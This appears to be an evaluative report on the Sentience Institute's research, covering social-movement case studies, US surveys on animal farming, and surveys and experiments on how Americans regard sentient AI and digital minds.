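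Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, combined the institute's five case studies with several by other researchers. He found that laws can change without public support, and that policymakers' attitudes affect the outcome more than public opinion does. Advocates should therefore sometimes approach decision-makers directly instead of winning over the public first. A separate institute review, summarised in Sentience Institute (2021), suggests that changing policy also shifts public opinion more effectively than direct persuasion does.

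Harris cautioned that unpopular laws are harder to pass where voters can easily call a referendum, and that politicians pay more attention to the public on moral questions than on technical ones. His advice therefore works better for food labelling than for a ban on factory farming, the kind of law the institute most wants.

### How much can a handful of cases prove?

Harris looked for patterns across movements by scoring each one on 43 measures, including its success and his rough impression of how it divided its resources among tactics. He then calculated rank correlations, which show whether movements that score high on one measure tend to score high on another. The 43 measures form 903 possible pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 45 of them would look significant by chance even if none of the measures were related. Harris did not test every pair, and he left out some significant results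 he considered especially misleading. He treated the statistics as only one input to his thinking, which seems right.

Some of the results did not fit the institute's views. More successful movements tended to spend less on corporate campaigns, which press companies to change their practices. Harris noted that this is weak evidence against favouring institutional change, since corporate campaigns are one of the most common ways to pursue it. The more successful movements also spent more on education and changing attitudes. Harris still advised animal groups to shift money away from efforts to change individuals. In 2016 the largest American farmed-animal groups devoted 46% of their resources to public opinion and personal diets, and 7% to policy and law.

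The institute acknowledges that one case can show only a little. Harris (2021) explains in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* that the studies try to establish that a factor probably played a part, not how large a part, because nobody can rerun history without it. A pattern that recurs across movements deserves more weight. But the researchers choose the movements, and they gave low priority to the American civil rights and gay rights movements because the people who stood to benefit led them. This is a sensible way to find close parallels to animal advocacy, though another team might choose other movements and see different patterns. The synthesis also drew on Animal Charity Evaluators' study of American environmentalism. The evaluator's page *Social Movement Analysis* calls that movement a particularly promising case because, like animal advocacy, it needs allies to speak for those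 without political power and has concentrated on changing what consumers do.

Case studies like these are best at refuting sweeping claims. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that the law never moves ahead of public opinion. Case studies are much worse at showing whether a charity would help more animals by spending its next $100,000 on lobbying or on leaflets.

### What Americans say about animal farming

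The Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) survey asks a nationally representative sample of US adults what they think of animal farming and its alternatives. In 2021, according to the Sentience Institute, 74.6% were uncomfortable with the way the industry uses animals and 49.1% supported a ban on slaughterhouses. In the first survey, in 2017, the figures were 70% and 47%.

Those numbers are surprising in a country where perhaps one person in 20 is vegetarian, and other answers in the survey give reason to doubt them. In 2017 only 33% wanted to ban animal farming, so at least 14% of adults must have supported closing slaughterhouses while opposing a ban on animal farming, even though closing slaughterhouses would end most of it. More than 97% also agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose. Many respondents probably expressed a dislike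 of slaughter without considering how a ban would affect what they could eat.

Anthis and Anthis cautioned that survey respondents may give answers that make them look good, and that attitudes often differ from actions. They still suggested that support for strong measures might match or exceed what the abolitionists had when they launched their first petition. The comparison overstates the modern movement's support, because answering a survey, unlike signing a petition, is not a political act.

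Changes over time are more informative, since a misleading question should skew answers in roughly the same way each year. Opposition to animal farming and support for alternatives stayed stable between 2017 and 2020. The share of people who called animal farming one of the most important social issues fell between 2017 and 2019 and did not recover by 2020. An advocate could reasonably be more worried by that fall than reassured by the support for a ban.

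### Do reforms and new foods make people complacent?

Animal advocates have long debated whether welfare reforms build momentum for further change or reassure people that farming is now humane. The institute tested this in an experiment with 1,520 people, which it published in the journal *Anthrozoös*. Some participants read about current farming practices, some about reforms such as cage-free eggs, and the rest about an unrelated topic. The researchers compared how strongly each group opposed animal farming.

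People who read about current farming were slightly more opposed than the control group, who read about an unrelated topic. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations, which means a random person from the farming group would be more opposed than a random person from the control group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. People who read about reforms were in between, 0.10 standard deviations above the control group and 0.07 below the farming group, but neither difference was statistically significant.

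News of reforms could still have an effect. If the three groups were equal in size, each comparison had a margin of error of about 0.12. So reading about reforms could have raised opposition by as much as 0.22 compared with the control group, but is unlikely to have lowered it by more than about 0.02. This is mildly good news for reformers, but it covers only the effect of reading one text, while a real campaign lasts for years and also changes what shoppers see on egg cartons.

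In another experiment, telling people about plant-based and cultured meat reduced their opposition to animal farming, with certain other factors held equal. Perhaps they thought technology would solve the problem without their help. Anthis concluded only that advocates should be careful how they praise vegan food, not that they should stop. Once people can buy better substitutes, they might still find a ban on animal farming easier to accept, even if hearing about the substitutes beforehand weakens their moral objections.

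### Did advocates use the research?

In 2017 the founders, Anthis and Anthis, said they planned to shift towards outreach and movement-building, for instance by publishing career advice, if their research produced no new insights that made a significant difference to advocates' decisions. If it did produce such insights but advocates neglected them, the institute would consider acting on them itself.

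The Sentience Institute says that in 2019 it advised four new nonprofits and a cultivated meat startup, and continued to advise several major nonprofits. It described several leaders in the field as avid readers who were eager to use its findings. But in its annual summaries from 2019 to 2022, it did not name any decision that these organisations changed as a result.

Publications by other groups show that advocates read the institute's work. Faunalytics, which provides research to animal advocates, summarised both the antislavery and the Fair Trade studies. Jamie Harris wrote the summary of the antislavery study, *What Can British Anti-Slavery Teach Us About Animal Advocacy?*, and praised the study as thorough and careful, but Harris had reviewed it before publication and later joined the institute. Animal Charity Evaluators also mentioned the antislavery study and welcomed such research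 by other groups. The grants from the Animal Welfare Fund in 2017 and 2018 suggest that funders thought the institute promising, but they came too early to show what its research achieved.

A member of the protest group Animal Rebellion commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*. The commenter had shared the article with the group's strategy team and found it "validating" because the group was already doing some of what Harris recommended. The commenter was less convinced by his advice to worry less about public attention, and pointed out that one of the group's actions had earned more than 150 media mentions.

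Even a broad shift towards institutional campaigns would be hard to credit to the institute, because advocates were already pressuring food companies into cage-free pledges when it opened. Its later move to digital minds does not settle whether the research passed the founders' test, because Ladak's stated reasons for the move concerned funding and the work of other groups, not whether animal advocates had changed their decisions.

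## What has it found about how people regard digital minds?

The institute's work on digital minds follows an agenda that Anthis published in March 2023. Its five questions are which digital minds will exist, how humans will react to them, what their philosophical nature is, what kind of society they will create, and which strategies would most improve a future that includes them. Anthis wanted research to come before campaigns and policy work because first impressions of a technology can last, as he thought they had with genetically modified food and nuclear energy. Also, so few people had studied digital minds that a handful of new projects could change which message looked best. But he warned against waiting too long, because worse ideas might take hold first.

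Most of the institute's own studies are about how people react to digital minds. In 2021, Harris and Anthis reviewed 294 works on the moral consideration of artificial entities to find gaps in the literature. They found wide agreement among scholars that some of these entities could one day deserve moral consideration, but very little data on what the public thought. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris found that scholars in the area often seemed unaware of each other's work.

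### What Americans say about sentient AIs

The institute's main work on this question is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. For the first wave, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) questioned 1,232 people in late 2021 and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The institute questioned another 1,169 people in spring 2023 and 1,099 in late 2024, and ran a supplement on AI safety in 2023. It ran a further wave in 2025, but Pauketat gave no results from it in her latest annual summary.

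Most questions ask how far people agree with a statement. In 2021, 74.9% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 48.3% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle. Both figures exclude people who chose "no opinion". If a fifth of the sample had no opinion on the moral circle, for example, the 48.3% would be about 39% of everyone asked.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and moral concern was generally higher than they expected. But the statements stipulate that the AI is sentient, so people can agree with them while believing that no machine will ever feel anything. People also endorsed respect more readily than legal rights. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, a press release on the 2023 results, reports that 71% agreed with the statement about respect, but 38% supported legal rights. A bill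 of rights for sentient AIs had 39% support. In 2021, most people agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, and respondents gave animals and the environment considerably more moral consideration than sentient AIs.

In 2023, about 20% of respondents thought at least some existing AIs were sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was, according to Anthis and colleagues' *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the main paper on the survey. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) cites a poll, taken before ChatGPT's release, in which 3.4% of philosophers thought at least some existing AIs were sentient.

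The public may also use "sentience" more broadly than the institute and its survey do. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) asked 124 people to define sentience and autonomy in their own words. The definitions of sentience mixed feeling with thinking, awareness and consciousness, so someone who calls ChatGPT sentient may partly mean that it seems to think.

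### Did ChatGPT change their minds?

Anthis and colleagues found that moral concern for AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. The institute's earlier report on the 2023 wave, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), describes public opinion as largely unchanged. Only nine of 93 comparisons with 2021 showed a significant change after correcting for the number of tests. People felt more threatened by AI, saw more mind in it, and expressed more concern for animal-like companion robots. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell by about four percentage points, and support for welfare standards to protect them also fell, but neither drop was significant.

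Both accounts can be right, because the reported rise in concern comes from an index that averages 11 questions about particular kinds of AI, from personal assistants to exact digital copies of human brains. Averaging cancels out some of the noise in single answers, so a small shift in the index can be statistically significant even when hardly any of the individual questions shows a significant change. People seem to have become slightly more sympathetic to specific kinds of AI without becoming any more willing to protect sentient AIs in general. Pauketat and colleagues compared this pattern to how people treat farmed animals, acknowledging their sentience but not giving them the protection they need.

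The belief that sentient AIs already exist was about as common in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, as in 2021, and was at 17% in 2024, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. But support for banning the development of sentient AI grew from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024.

That trend is probably real, but the answers depend almost as much on the context of the question as on the year. The press release gives 69% support for 2023, apparently from the supplement, which emphasized AI's dangers more. Support differed by seven points between the two 2023 surveys, nearly as much as it rose over three years.

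### A different sample gives different answers

In 2024 the institute also gave the survey to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Its usual sample comes from commercial survey panels. Pauketat and colleagues found that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. On Prolific, 57% supported the ban, compared with 66% in the usual sample, and 11% thought sentient AIs existed, compared with 17%. Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI.

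The Prolific respondents were more educated and more liberal than the usual sample, and 64% had had a conversation with an AI, compared with 29%. Yet the background differences the researchers measured explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so reweighting the Prolific answers by age, politics or experience with AI would leave most of the gap.

The institute trusts the usual sample more because it matches the census more closely. That is reasonable, but Prolific has a reputation for high-quality data, and part of the gap may come from differences in how carefully people answer. The true share of Americans who believe in sentient AI is therefore less certain than the survey's roughly three-point margin of error suggests.

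The institute recruited participants for several of its experiments through Prolific, an online research platform. Researchers can compare groups fairly when they assign participants at random, but the average level of concern in an experiment may not match the country's, and a message that works on Prolific might work less well elsewhere.

### Real AIs rank below ants

The AIMS survey asks mostly about AIs that do not exist, or at least that most people do not believe exist. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) asked about real ones. The researchers showed 975 Americans pictures and short descriptions of 14 AIs and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human. Each person rated 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100.

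Agency here means the ability to plan and exercise self-control, and experience means the ability to feel pain and pleasure. Moral agency is responsibility for doing right or wrong. Moral patiency covers how wrong it would be to harm something and how much moral concern it deserves.

| Average rating | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.9 | Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy: 39.4 | Rock: 4.0 | 93.7 |
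| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 4.9 | Jennie: 16.9 | Plate: 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car: 54.6 | Plate: 9.3 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18.4 | Jennie: 35.9 | Rock: 11.7 | 95.4 |

Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling as a rock. This fits the AIMS result that one in ten people think ChatGPT is sentient, since the other nine would pull the average down. Every AI scored below an ant on moral patiency.

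Every AI also scored below a river and a corporation, which few people think can suffer, so moral patiency in this study must include more than concern for a being's own feelings. For example, harming a river hurts the people and animals that depend on it. The Tesla's score for moral agency, close to a chimpanzee's, also needs careful interpretation. One of the two questions behind it asked how wrong it would be for the car to harm a person, and some participants may have been thinking about how bad a crash would be.

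### Who gets sympathy, and from whom?

*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) used a conjoint experiment to find out which features make people care about one AI more than another. Market researchers developed this method to learn which features of a product matter to buyers. A participant might choose between two imaginary AIs, one that has a human-like body and cooperates with people but shows no emotion, and another that has no body and is uncooperative but expresses emotion. Because the AIs differ in several ways at once, a single choice doesn't show which feature mattered. By varying the features at random over many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each one matters on average.

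The experiment covered 11 features. Anthis reported that a physical body and prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps others, had the largest effects on moral consideration. Emotional expression was also among the stronger influences. The importance of a body fits Jennie's high score and the rise in concern for companion robots in the 2023 survey. These results are bad news for the institute's long-term aims, because it worries most about vast numbers of digital workers that may have neither a body nor an appealing manner. A company could also win sympathy for an unfeeling product by making it look and act friendly.

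In a separate study, Pauketat and Anthis examined which personal characteristics predict how much moral consideration people give AIs. They surveyed 300 people, who placed AI and robots further out in their moral circles than apple trees and murderers. Substratism and being a science-fiction fan were among the strongest predictors. The substratism result is less informative than it sounds, because a person who discounts a being for running on silicon will almost by definition give AIs less consideration.

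The AIMS survey supports the science-fiction result. In 2021, people who read or watched more about robots and AI, whether fiction or news, scored higher on five of the survey's six measures of moral consideration. Owning a robot or AI device did not predict any of them. The survey cannot show whether stories make people more sympathetic or sympathetic people seek out such stories. Pauketat and colleagues developed the idea in a 2025 paper on "world-making", arguing that the futures people imagine affect the technology and policies they later create.

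Owning a robot vacuum cleaner is a poor test of how closer contact with digital minds affects people. Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, and described digital companionship as an emerging kind of relationship. Because these users chose to spend a lot of time with chatbots, their answers can show what such relationships are like but not how the average person would respond to one.

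### Can people be moved to care?

Advocates often ask people to imagine life from someone else's point of view. The institute tested this in experiments that asked people to imagine the point of view of a pig or an artificial entity, and found no overall effect. The exercise might still help some people or work better in a longer form, but the result gives reason not to assume that a technique for building sympathy between human groups will also work for other minds.

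In four experiments with 2,702 people in total, Pauketat and colleagues varied how they described an AI. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In one version Corion is autonomous. When a cool breeze enters the room, it switches itself on, abandons its maths and decides to read about wind. In another version it is sentient and feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Some participants read that Corion was both autonomous and sentient, and others that it was neither. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

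The descriptions greatly changed how people saw Corion's mind. In the experiment that tested sentience alone, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind by 2.14 standard deviations, but the effects on moral consideration were much smaller. Agreement that fairness applies to AIs rose by 0.26 standard deviations, and a score for how people should treat AIs rose by 0.24, which just missed statistical significance. With a 0.24 increase, a randomly chosen person who read about the sentient Corion would outscore one who read about the unfeeling version about 57% of the time. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, sentience accounted for only about 2% of the variation in either moral score.

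Averaged over every outcome in the four experiments, sentience had an effect of 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy 0.70. These averages are high partly because they include the ratings of Corion's mind, where the effects were very large. The moral effects may still understate people's sympathy, because the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, and a participant might have felt sorry for Corion without concluding anything about other machines.

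Autonomy also raised moral consideration, even when Corion could not feel. The institute holds that a being's interests count because it is sentient, but the public evidently responds to other things as well. In the two experiments that combined the descriptions, participants gave the least moral consideration to an AI with neither capacity, and adding autonomy to sentience raised their consideration little or not at all.

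### Fear and sympathy

In 2021, 57.7% of respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, 63.4% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 64.6% supported a ban on robot-human hybrids, according to the version of *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum. People might support a ban on sentient AI because they want to prevent suffering or because they fear the technology. Concern for the welfare of machines does not explain why the other two bans were more popular, so the answers suggest a more general unease.

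The institute worries that fear of AI could reduce sympathy for it. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) found in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that respondents to the 2023 supplement who saw more risk in AI tended to show less concern for how humans treat it. They wrote that every wave of AIMS suggested such a link. But the 2021 report found no correlation between caution about sentient AI and moral consideration of it. Caution correlated only with predictions that the welfare of sentient AIs would matter less as a social issue in future and that there would be less need to advocate for them.

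The Corion experiments also count against a simple trade-off between fear of AI and moral concern for it. In the first experiment, autonomy made people see AI as more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations, but also raised their score for how people should treat AIs, by 0.44. Sentience increased perceived harm in only one of the three experiments that tested it. It increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in the next and had no effect in the last, so it is hard to conclude much about policy from them.

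In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Justin Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 supplement to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for regulation. Trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems all helped predict support for measures ranging from slower development to bans on data centres, as did perceived risk. Only 23% of Americans trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits.

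One AI's misbehavior could also damage the reputation of other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes two experiments in which people read about an assistant that had done something wrong. In the first, the assistant was either a chatbot or a human personal assistant, and participants judged the whole group more harshly in both cases. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. Participants judged other AIs more harshly but not other humans, perhaps because AIs seemed more alike. The effect on other AIs therefore appeared in both experiments, but the double standard appeared only in the second.

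### How far does the evidence reach?

Other researchers have found less support for protecting AIs. Ladak and colleagues cite a survey by Gabriel Lima and colleagues about 11 possible rights for AIs, in which most people only weakly supported protection from cruelty and did not support the other ten. They also cite a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues whose participants put an intelligent robot, a supercomputer and a self-driving car at the edge of their moral circles. Both results are compatible with AIMS, since people can want to protect an AI that feels without seeing a reason to protect one that may not. But the 75% support for respect does not measure how Americans regard today's AI.

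All participants in the AIMS survey, the ratings study and the Corion experiments lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may see machines differently. The studies also relied almost entirely on what people said. Most Americans believe that farmed animals feel pain but still eat meat, so people who agree that torturing a sentient AI is wrong may not give up a useful product to prevent it. A better test would ask participants to sacrifice money or convenience for an AI they believed could suffer.

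Outside researchers can check the survey results because the data set, Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, is public and free to use. So far the institute lists three published papers based on the data, all co-written by its own researchers. *New Scientist* discussed the survey in 2024, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, cites the main AIMS paper.
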